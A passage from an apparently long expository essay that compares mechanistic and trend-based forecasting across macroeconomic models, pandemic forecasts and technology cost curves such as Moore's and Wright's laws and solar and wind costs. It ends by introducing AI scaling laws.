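The detailed model, which included the rest of the world, was usually less accurate than the model that left it out, even though leaving it out is unrealistic for three countries that trade heavily. The detailed model did significantly better in only one case, forecasting Canadian output three years ahead.

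The detailed model might have lost because its account of trade is wrong or because it has too many parameters to estimate. To separate these explanations, Kolasa and Rubaszek generated 27 artificial histories from the detailed model, so its account of trade was correct for this data. They centred its priors on the true parameter values and made foreign shocks large enough to cause a quarter of the variation in output. The detailed model now forecast better, but the typical gain was only 5 per cent for output and 2 per cent for prices and interest rates. The gain would have been significant on a standard test in 23 per cent of cases for output, and less often for prices and interest rates.

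This is the trade-off from the earlier derivation in a realistic setting. The extra causes were real, but having to estimate them removed most of the benefit of including them. If the true model forecasts only 5 per cent better, a model with a few mistakes in its description of trade could easily forecast worse.

The same extra data gave mixed results in BVARs, which are purely statistical models. Adding all the foreign series reduced the error for British prices four quarters ahead by 30 per cent, but increased it for Australian output by 40 per cent.

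### Adding up the parts

A forecaster can also add detail by predicting the parts of a total separately. This helps when the parts behave differently. Suppose a total has two independent parts, each with a variance of 1. In one part, 90 per cent of any departure from average carries over to the next quarter, and in the other only 10 per cent does. If she forecasts them separately, her expected squared error is

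(1 − 0.9²) + (1 − 0.1²) = 1.18

The total has a variance of 2, and on average half of its departure from average carries over. If she forecasts it directly from its last value, her expected squared error is

2 × (1 − 0.5²) = 1.50

Forecasting each part separately reduces the forecaster's typical error by about 11 per cent. If half of each part's departure carried over, the two methods would be equally accurate.

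Forecasting parts separately can be less accurate than forecasting their total directly when the parts offset each other. Suppose households always spend 100, usually half in shops and half online, but this quarter they spent 60 in shops and 40 online. A forecaster might reasonably predict that shop spending will stay at 60 and online spending will return to 50. Those forecasts add up to 110, even though total spending is always 100.

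Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches made this point more generally in 1960. They argued that economists know too little about individual firms or households to write accurate equations for each, and that many of the mistakes cancel out in the total. An equation for the total can therefore explain it better than the sum of the separate equations.

In 2011 David Hendry and Kirstin Hubrich proposed a compromise in which the forecaster predicts the total directly but includes the parts among the predictors. She can then use what energy prices imply for overall inflation without having to forecast energy prices. Their simulations and forecasts of American inflation supported the idea, provided that the forecaster selects or condenses the parts to limit the number of coefficients to estimate. This fits the mixed evidence on disaggregation that Giacomini reviewed.

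### Unequal households and simulated firms

Economists have also tried to make the people in their models more realistic. Most DSGE models use one household to represent everyone. Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models have many households with different incomes and savings. These differences matter because a household with no savings will spend most of any extra income, while a rich one may spend almost none.

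In 2023 Sushant Acharya, Marco Del Negro and colleagues compared forecasts from a leading HANK model with those from the Smets–Wouters model. The HANK model was notably less accurate for measures of real activity. It did particularly badly on consumption, which is disappointing because the two kinds of model differ mainly in how they treat household spending. One HANK model's poor forecasts don't show that inequality is unimportant, and economists can't use a representative household to study who gains and loses from a policy.

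Agent-based models go further by simulating individual firms and households that follow rules of thumb, then adding up the results. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues built one for Austria with millions of simulated agents, using detailed national accounts, business records and census data. In 2023 they reported that its forecasts could compete with those of VAR and DSGE models, and presented it as the first agent-based model to do so.

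Using that much data probably helped, because a modeller can look up an industry's size and suppliers instead of estimating them from a short history of GDP. But the model also relies on extrapolation, since its simulated firms use simple autoregressions to predict growth and inflation. It can forecast individual industries, which a three-variable VAR can't, so someone who needs those forecasts may prefer it even if the two are equally accurate on GDP.

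## Does mechanism help when conditions change?

Defenders of microfounded models expect them to do better after a structural break than their average record suggests. They base this on the Lucas critique, which implies that a model of why firms invest and households borrow may still hold even if a trend ends with the conditions that produced it.

A fair test needs a model that contained the right mechanism before conditions changed. Economists can always add the mechanism afterwards, and the revised model may then do well in a backtest on the crisis that prompted the revision. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 is hard to use as a fair test because the standard DSGE models of the time left out banks and housing.

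### How falling asset values tighten credit

Economists added a mechanism called a financial friction, which in these models makes borrowing more restricted or more expensive when asset values fall.

Suppose a bank lends households up to 80 per cent of the value of their homes. A family with a $300,000 house can borrow $240,000. If house prices fall by 20 per cent, the limit drops to $192,000, and a family that had borrowed the maximum has to cut its debt by $48,000. It spends less, and so do its neighbours, which can push house prices down further.

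Firms face a similar problem. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, replaced one equation of the Smets–Wouters model with two, and added a third for the wealth of firms' owners. Leaving out one shock, the main new equation is

s = ζ(q + k − n) + v

Here s is the spread, the extra return that lenders and investors require above the safe interest rate. The price of capital is q, its quantity is k, and the owners' net worth is n, all in logarithms. The last term, v, rises when lending becomes riskier. The parameter ζ sets how strongly the spread responds to debt. If ζ and the financial shocks are zero, the model reduces to the original.

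Suppose a firm has $100 million of capital, half of it paid for with debt. If the capital loses 10 per cent of its value, the debt stays at $50 million and net worth falls from $50 million to $40 million. The ratio of capital to net worth rises from 2 to 2.25, or by 0.118 in logarithms. If ζ is 0.05, the spread rises by about 0.6 percentage points. The firm then invests less, which lowers the price of capital and reduces net worth again. Economists call this loop the financial accelerator.

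In 1999, Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published the version that most later models use. So the idea was available well before the crisis, but few forecasters were using it.

### Forecasting the Great Recession

Del Negro and Schorfheide reran their models with only the data available on three dates in 2007–2009 and compared the results with Blue Chip, a survey of private forecasters. In October 2007, the private forecasters expected the American economy to grow by at least 0.5 per cent a quarter. The Smets–Wouters model without financial frictions forecast growth barely above zero in early 2008. The versions with frictions gave slightly lower forecasts, with a 50 per cent or higher chance of the economy shrinking in each quarter.

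All the DSGE versions picked up the slowdown of late 2007 and early 2008, but none predicted the collapse after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Most of their early advantage over the private forecasters didn't come from including financial frictions, because the model without those frictions was nearly as pessimistic.

Del Negro and Schorfheide conclude that the model with frictions compares well with the private forecasts over the whole episode. One version also used the latest quarter's interest rate and credit spread, which were available before the GDP figures. That version still had less information than the private forecasters, who could read the news.

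The backtest used the data available at each date, but Del Negro and Schorfheide chose the model after the crisis. Someone choosing in 2007 would have had to pick this extension over many others. The model without frictions could also explain the recession after it happened. In that model, two shocks that stand in for trouble in financial markets account for most of the fall in output, but the model could not predict those shocks.

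The recovery after the crisis provides a test that relies less on hindsight. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), the New York Fed's DSGE model was about as accurate in real time as private forecasters during that period. Its GDP growth forecasts were quite a bit more accurate than the median projection of the Federal Reserve's policymakers. However, New York Fed economists were assessing their own model, and comparing it with human forecasters doesn't show how much the frictions contributed to its accuracy.

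### What frictions cost in normal times

A mechanism that improves forecasts in a crisis may make them worse at other times. Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014) measured both effects in *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions* by comparing three models of the American economy. The first was a basic DSGE model similar to Smets and Wouters's. The second added the financial accelerator for firms, and the third added housing and a borrowing limit for households. They estimated each model on data from 1970 up to the forecast date and made forecasts for 1990–2010.

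The table shows errors four quarters ahead, divided by the basic model's error. The crisis period runs from the end of 2007 to the end of 2010. The last two columns are for a simple average of the three models' forecasts.

| Forecast | Firms, normal | Firms, crisis | Housing, normal | Housing, crisis | Average, normal | Average, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
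| Consumption | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Hours worked | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Prices | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 3.08 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Interest rate | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

In the crisis, the housing model forecast output a third more accurately than the basic model and hours worked twice as accurately. But its error for prices was three times as large, and in normal times its output forecasts were much worse. The accelerator for firms, the more popular of the two frictions, did little to improve output forecasts in the crisis and made forecasts of investment and hours worse.

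Whether the housing model was worth using depends on how often crises happen. When the two periods are weighted by their number of forecasts, the basic and housing models have about the same typical output error for 1990–2010, at 2.27 and 2.28 per cent. The error is 2.08 per cent for the model with frictions for firms and 1.94 per cent for the average of all three models' forecasts. A forecaster in 1990 who didn't know what kind of crisis was coming would have done best by averaging the forecasts.

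The housing model may also have done well in the crisis partly because its forecasts tend to be low, which helps when output falls. In normal times, its four-quarter output forecasts were too low by 1.3 per cent on average, while the basic model's were too high by 0.6 per cent, a gap of 1.9 points. During the crisis the gap was 2.5 points, so only about a quarter of it was new. At eight quarters, the gap was slightly larger in normal times than in the crisis.

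Kolasa and Rubaszek instead attribute the result to the housing model's data on house prices, mortgages and home building, because the crisis began in housing. Economists had published the housing friction by 2005, before the crisis, but the version tested here also uses a treatment of banks from 2010. Kolasa and Rubaszek chose to test housing after it was known that the crisis had started there, and their crisis results rest on 13 quarters from one recession.

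Adding frictions also usually widened the forecasts' probability ranges in normal times, when the basic model's ranges were already too wide. One quarter ahead, both extended models had significantly worse logarithmic scores than the basic model for the seven variables together. In the crisis, the housing model scored significantly better than the basic model, and the model with frictions for firms scored significantly worse.

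### A better theory or just more data

A model with financial frictions usually uses extra data on credit, so any improvement in its forecasts might come from the data rather than the theory. *Expectation Formation, Financial Frictions, and Forecasting Performance* (Holtemöller and Schult, 2018) separated the two by giving a credit spread to both a plain VAR and a DSGE model. The forecasts ran from late 2006 to 2017 and covered the United States, Britain and the euro area.

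They also removed the DSGE model's price and wage rigidities, which stop firms and workers from adjusting freely, to test whether these older parts mattered. The table shows forecast errors for output growth four quarters ahead, divided by the error of a VAR without the spread.

| Economy and data | DSGE without rigidities | DSGE with rigidities | With rigidities and frictions | VAR with spread |
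|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1954 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| United States, short sample | 2.24 | 3.28 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Britain, from 1999 | 1.10 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Euro area, from 1999 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.13 |

In the United States, adding the spread to the VAR made its output forecasts slightly worse, while adding it to the DSGE model through the financial accelerator improved that model's forecasts. Holtemöller and Schult conclude that economists had neglected the role of financial markets in the economy, rather than an important variable. This is some of the best evidence that the theory itself improved the forecasts, although Britain doesn't fit the pattern.

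They also conclude that frictions improve forecasts only during financial crises, while price and wage rigidities help systematically. Both conclusions are less certain than they sound. They didn't score forecasts for the crisis separately, so the first conclusion rests largely on charts in which the friction model came closer to the depth of the American recession in 2009. In Britain and the euro area, even the one-quarter-ahead forecasts followed the downturn late or missed it.

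The rigidities did help in the United States when the models had data from 1954. Including them cut the relative error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 4.67 to 0.75 for output growth and from 4.12 to 1.05 for inflation. But they didn't help in Britain, and in the euro area only wage rigidities improved output forecasts. The American result matters because these rigidities were in the standard model before 2008, so nobody added them to explain the crisis. The frictions in this test came from a model published in 2015.

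All these figures are also sensitive to Holtemöller and Schult's use of percentage errors, which become very large when growth is close to zero. Missing by half a percentage point is a 100 per cent error if growth was 0.5 per cent and a 1,000 per cent error if it was 0.05 per cent, so a few quarters of near-zero growth can determine the result of the comparison.

Adaptive learning is another mechanism meant to cope with change. People in the model revise their forecasting rules each quarter instead of knowing how the whole economy works. Adaptive learning fitted past data better in every region, but it didn't significantly improve forecasts of output or inflation in the standard model. When the models used the full sample, it made US forecasts one and two years ahead significantly worse, judged on all variables together.

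Purely statistical models, like mechanistic ones, can forecast better than simpler benchmarks in recessions. Siliverstovs (2017) re-examined a statistical model of American growth that had beaten such benchmarks over 1985–2011 and found that most of its advantage came from a few recession quarters, especially in the Great Recession. Model size alone doesn't explain such gains, since *Forecasting GDP during and after the Great Recession* found that large statistical models were not systematically more accurate than small ones in six rich countries over 2008–2014. The large models' coefficients were also highly unstable in 2008–2009.

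*Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 11 DSGE models and 2 BVARs for the United States and the euro area. No model was best throughout. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons. DSGE models with financial frictions, a flexible inflation target or a more detailed labour market improved forecasts in recessions. The BVARs forecast interest rates especially well, most of all in expansions.

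This supports the claim that detail helps when conditions change, but it is hard to act on because a forecaster would have to switch models before the recession, and official recession dates come late. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Čapek and colleagues also found that adding shocks designed for COVID-19 gave only temporary gains, and no one could have added those shocks before 2020.

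### When the average shifts

Michael Clements and David Hendry reached nearly the opposite conclusion about structural breaks. In two books published in 1998 and 1999, they argued that the main cause of serious forecast failure is a shift in the average level of a series. In many structural models, the economy returns to an equilibrium. If that equilibrium moves and the model isn't updated, it keeps forecasting a return to the old level. A cruder rule that forecasts from the latest values adapts much sooner.

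Suppose growth has averaged 3 per cent, and half of any gap from the average carries over to the next quarter. The structural forecast is

3 + 0.5 × (last quarter's growth − 3)

Average growth now drops to 1 per cent, and nobody tells the forecaster.

| Quarter | Actual growth | Structural forecast | No-change forecast | Structural forecast plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
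| 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| RMSFE, quarters 2–5 | | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Every method misses the first quarter by 1.8 points. After that, the structural forecast is always too high, while the no-change forecast misses in both directions by smaller amounts. The structural model overshoots more when it forecasts further ahead. After quarter 1, it predicts 2.9 per cent for four quarters later, almost back to the old average.

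The last column shows a common fix, which Hendry and Clements call an intercept correction. The forecaster keeps her model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. This removes most of the bias but adds noise. Lucas had praised forecasters for doing something similar.

The no-change rule adapts quickly, but when the average is stable, its typical error in this example is about 15 per cent larger than the structural model's, because the rule treats every random movement as permanent. Which method is better depends on how often the average shifts and by how much.

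Knowing the cause still helps if the forecaster can use it to work out the new average. A forecaster who knew that average growth had fallen to 1 per cent could replace the 3 in the formula with 1, and her RMSFE over quarters 2–5 would be 0.38, the lowest of all. Hendry and Clements's argument therefore counts against using a mechanism whose equilibrium stays fixed, but not against understanding what moved the equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to a shift in a growth rate, such as the speed-up in several measures of AI progress in 2024.

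Kolasa and Rubaszek's basic model has the fault that Hendry and Clements describe. American prices rose by an average of 1.36 per cent a quarter in 1970–1989 and 0.58 per cent in 1990–2007. The model was fitted to data from the earlier decades, and its forecasts of the price level sixteen quarters ahead were too high by 5 per cent on average. Kolasa and Rubaszek give the fall in inflation as one explanation.

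Discarding old data is one way to adapt, and it suits simple models better. When Holtemöller and Schult estimated their VAR on the short sample, its error in forecasting American output growth four quarters ahead fell by about half. The error of their standard DSGE model more than tripled. A model with more parameters needs a longer history, which makes it harder to discard the part that no longer applies.

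### Mechanism in the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a test outside economics, where the mechanism was old and well understood. Epidemiologists have used compartmental models since the 1920s. These models divide a population into people who can catch a disease, have it or have recovered from it, and calculate how fast people move between the groups. Statistical models of the epidemic instead extrapolated from recent counts of cases or deaths.

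From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected both kinds of forecast every week and scored them on the same targets. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 models' forecasts of deaths up to October 2021, mainly one to four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models beat a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal this week's, with a range based on past changes. An ensemble that combined the models' forecasts was the most consistently accurate.

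Katharine Sherratt and colleagues compared the accuracy of mechanistic, statistical and other types of model, using 47 models from the European hub, which also forecast one to four weeks ahead. After adjusting for country, horizon and stage of the epidemic, they found very little difference between the types.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a city of one million has 1,000 new cases this week, and each case leads to 1.2 more the following week. After four weeks there are about 2,070 new cases a week. The compartmental model also accounts for each infection leaving fewer people to infect, but this barely changes the forecast, because only about 6,400 people, or 0.6 per cent of the city, catch the disease in those four weeks. If people become cautious and each case leads to only 0.9 more, the weekly figure falls to about 660. The model correctly describes how infection spreads, but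 the forecast depends mostly on behaviour, which the modeller has to extrapolate or guess.

Covid-19 forecasts did worst when the epidemic was changing fastest. Velma Lopez and colleagues studied forecasts of state-level cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. Most teams beat the baseline overall. But as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 per cent of the time contained it less than half the time.

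Four weeks may be too short for mechanism to improve a forecast. Over several months, the number of people still able to catch the disease can change a great deal, which a compartmental model accounts for and a simple trend doesn't. But in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead, partly because forecasters also had to predict months of policy, behaviour and new variants.

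## Forecasts of technology costs

Few of the economic tests looked more than three years ahead. Forecasts of technology costs can be tested over much longer periods, because some cost records for products such as transistors, solar panels and plastics cover decades. Forecasters mostly use two simple rules. One is based only on the date and the other on a proposed cause, so comparing them is a small version of the dispute between trends and mechanisms.

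### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters have extended Moore's law from the number of transistors on a chip to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

y = B e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B sets the starting level. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, replaces time with x, the number of units ever made:

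y = B x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production, x, cuts the unit cost by the same fraction, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−w). A learning rate of 20 per cent means that w is about 0.32. At that rate, if a unit costs $100 when an industry has made 1,000, it will cost $80 when the industry has made 2,000 and $64 when it has made 4,000.

People usually interpret Wright's law as showing that industries learn by doing. This explanation gives little mechanistic detail, since cumulative production is only a proxy for the effort people have put in. But forecasters can use it to estimate how a subsidy that doubled production would affect costs, which they can't do with Moore's law.

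Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a constant rate. If it doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20 per cent, cost falls by 10.6 per cent a year, and a forecaster can find this trend without production data. If doublings then start to take four years, the forecasts differ. Over the next decade, cost falls to 33 per cent of its present level under Moore's law and to 57 per cent under Wright's law.

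### How large the errors were

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They made forecasts from each past year, which produced 37,745 errors for the five rules they kept.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" measured forecast errors in orders of magnitude and found that the square root of the typical error rose linearly with the forecast horizon. This square root started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the forecasting rule, and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With a starting value of 0.17 and growth of 0.025 a year, the typical forecast is off by about 9 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after ten and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

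Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The sixth rule, from the economist William Nordhaus, used both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Time and production had risen together, so it was hard to estimate how much each had contributed to the fall in cost. This is a severe case of the estimation problem that makes forecasts worse when a true cause is added to a model fitted to a short record.

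The backtest also gave Wright's law an advantage. The law predicts cost at a given level of production, and the backtest used actual production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found it only slightly ahead, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

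Researchers can distinguish Wright's law from an exponential trend only in cases where production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few. The Second World War provides some, because governments ordered weapons for reasons other than falling prices. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of that period which found that extra demand did lower costs. Even so, Wright's law predicted about as well as an exponential trend. So even if more production does lower costs, accounting for it may not make forecasts much more accurate.

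Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tried to predict the size of the errors themselves. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with a downward drift, so random shocks add up over the years. The expected squared error then grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from getting the slope wrong. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten and 100 at twenty. If a technology's yearly changes typically differ from their average by 10 per cent, the ten-year forecast is off by a factor of about 1.7. With 33 years of data, the factor is 1.4.

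Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in one year tended to carry over into the next. After allowing for this, the formula matched the errors well. Technologies that improved faster also improved less regularly. On the line Farmer and Lafond fitted, yearly changes deviate from the trend by about 10 per cent when cost falls 10 per cent a year, and by about 40 per cent when it falls 50 per cent a year. Forecasts of fast-falling AI prices therefore probably need wide ranges too.

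One of their forecasts can now be checked. In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt, and they expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, which implies about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was therefore about 30 per cent too high, well within the method's expected typical error of a factor of two at ten years.

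### How far the solar projections missed

Energy-system models are far more detailed. They represent power plants, fuels and demand, and many calculate the cheapest way to supply energy under a given climate policy. Versions that also include the wider economy and the climate are called integrated assessment models.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from energy-economy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, they fell by about 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the average projection, which therefore implied a 2020 cost almost four times the actual cost. Way and colleagues say most energy-economy models have also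 underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread.

Mechanistic structure may not be to blame for errors in forecasts of solar costs, because a model can describe power grids in detail and still take the future cost of solar from a table. Other models used Wright's law but set a floor below which cost could not fall or a cap on how fast capacity could grow. Suppose solar costs 100 today and its cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. Four doublings bring the cost down to 41. If a cap allows only two doublings, the forecast is 64. A floor of 70 would hold the forecast at 70 in either case.

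These limits can't explain the whole error. The world's solar capacity grew about 18-fold between 2010 and 2020, or just over four doublings. A forecaster who had known this and applied Wright's law with the 20 per cent learning rate typical of solar modules would have predicted a fall of about 60 per cent. That forecast would still have been too pessimistic, correcting only about half of the average projection's error on a logarithmic scale.

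Assuming limits on growth is not always a mistake. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if it continued on its past trend. They contrasted this with a high-renewables scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is less than half of energy use, so the trend was much too optimistic, while the agency's scenario now looks too cautious. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 at present growth rates, so growth has to slow before then.

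Newer projections are closer to the trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, taken from the database behind the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel. For solar, 85 per cent of the scenarios had costs above their median forecast, compared with 38 per cent for wind. Most of the solar gap disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' out-of-date starting costs. If a model's starting cost is 50 per cent too high, its later costs will also be 50 per cent too high, even if its rate of decline is right. This suggests that the remaining problem is outdated inputs rather than the models' structure. The comparison can show only that the models agree with the trend, since the accuracy of either can't be checked until 2040.

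### Asking experts instead

Experts can consider causes that Moore's and Wright's laws leave out, such as a new factory design or a coming shortage of silicon. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this helps by comparing experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from the two laws, scoring both against the costs observed in 2019. The laws' forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the laws'.

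Both methods predicted too little progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would be a structural break that neither the experts nor the curves predicted. They also caution, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they studied one period and a group of related technologies, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add extra progress to every trend. In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Experts have also been too optimistic in some cases. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

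### When one part of the cost stops falling

Baumgärtner and Farmer's 2026 paper is also a test of disaggregation. They collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs and split the cost of electricity into parts:

L = (I × C + O)/Y

L is the cost per unit of electricity, I is the investment per unit of capacity, C is the share of I that investors must recover each year, O is yearly operating cost and Y is yearly output. I is split into the main equipment (solar modules or wind turbines) and everything else, such as installation, wiring and permits.

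For solar, both parts of the investment cost have fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year, but the other costs haven't fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of capacity but harder to install. They forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35. In their forecast, solar falls to about $8, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows and Wright's law holds.

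A simple example shows why it helps to split the cost. Suppose a wind farm costs 100, half for turbines that get 4 per cent cheaper each year and half for installation, whose cost stays constant. At first, the total cost falls by 2 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | Extending the total | Adding up the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 91 |
| 25 | 60 | 68 |
| 50 | 36 | 56 |

When both parts of the cost fall at the same rate, as they have for solar, the two methods give the same forecast. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's tests, the detailed solar model did about as well as a simple learning curve.

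For wind, they removed the latest years of data, repeated the forecast and found no statistically significant difference from what happened. This is encouraging but doesn't establish the floor, because the two methods in the table give almost the same forecasts over a few years. They did not separately test the model's worldwide components, saying that two very short series would make such tests meaningless. Their floor has a better basis than one a modeller picks by judgement, but it still assumes that nobody will find a cheaper way to install turbines.

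Some cost floors have stronger support. Farmer and Lafond describe a breakdown of the cost of coal power in which fuel accounts for about 40 per cent. The price of coal has had no clear trend in 150 years. Typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel bill. Extrapolating a decline in the total cost would eventually predict a cost lower than these limits allow.

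### What explains cheaper solar modules

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, modelled the mechanism in more detail. They wrote an equation for the cost of a solar module based on its materials, its efficiency and the size of the factory, and filled in the values for three different years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
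| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price, $ per kg | 126 | 36 | 26 |
| Silicon used, cubic cm per square cm of wafer | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.04 |
| Share of output free of defects | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Factory output, megawatts a year | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |
| Module cost, $ per watt | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

One part of their equation gives the cost of silicon per watt. Leaving out the gaps between cells, it is

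vρp/(σηy)

Here v is the silicon used, ρ its density (2.33 grams per cubic centimetre), p its price per gram, σ the strength of sunlight (0.1 watts per square centimetre), η the efficiency and y the share of output without defects. The figures in the table give a silicon cost of about $12 per watt in 1980 and 17 cents in 2012. Manufacturers used thinner wafers, wasted less silicon, paid less per gram and got more power from each wafer.

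Because these changes multiply, the contribution of each depends on the others. Kavlak and colleagues derived a way to divide the decline among them. Higher efficiency contributed the most, almost 25 per cent. The researchers then traced the changes to human activities and found that research and development mattered most over the whole period, with larger factories nearly as important after 2001.

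This explanation is much more detailed than Wright's law, but it isn't evidence that the equation can forecast costs. Kavlak and colleagues calculated some of its terms, such as the cost of other materials, from the total module cost in each year, so the equation matches those totals by construction. To predict the 2012 cost from 2001, a forecaster would also have had to guess that factories would become 75 times larger and silicon more than a quarter cheaper. Kavlak and colleagues say researchers could adapt the method to make forecasts. Martin Green, a pioneer of solar cells, argued in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that the explanation itself overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. If he is right, even a complete list of the technical causes in 1980 would not have been enough to predict when they would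 occur.

### Which technologies have long records

All these backtests depend on which technologies have data. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, so a product that failed after five years could not appear. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They tested for improvement using the full record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. Of the 53 technologies they kept, 39 are chemicals or metals.

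Farmer and Lafond checked their results by removing a random half of their 53 technologies, and the pattern of forecast errors hardly changed. But that check can't show how technologies that were never in the sample would have affected the results. They estimated a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, using a method they had tested only on technologies that improved.

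Selection bias does less harm to a forecast that is conditional on how much gets built. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to parts of fusion plants, such as magnets and lasers, and treats learning as a source of uncertainty. No commercial fusion plant exists, so the learning rates must come from other technologies, mostly ones that succeeded. Those rates are reasonable for estimating the cost of the hundredth plant, because a technology that gets that far has succeeded too, but much less reasonable for estimating the cost of fusion power in 2050, since the industry may never build a hundred plants. At a 20 per cent learning rate, a forecaster who expects four doublings of production and gets one will predict that costs fall to 41 per cent of their starting level when they actually fall to 80 per cent.

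## How well trends have predicted AI capability

Solar panel prices can be compared across decades, but most AI tests last only a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes extrapolation hard because once AI systems master a test, researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Forecasters have therefore looked for quantities that outlast a single test, and training loss has the best record among them.

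### Loss is easier to predict than skill

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it does this, and falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from training computation, or from the size of the model and the amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to several hundred models:

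L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The predicted loss never falls below 1.69, however large the model is.

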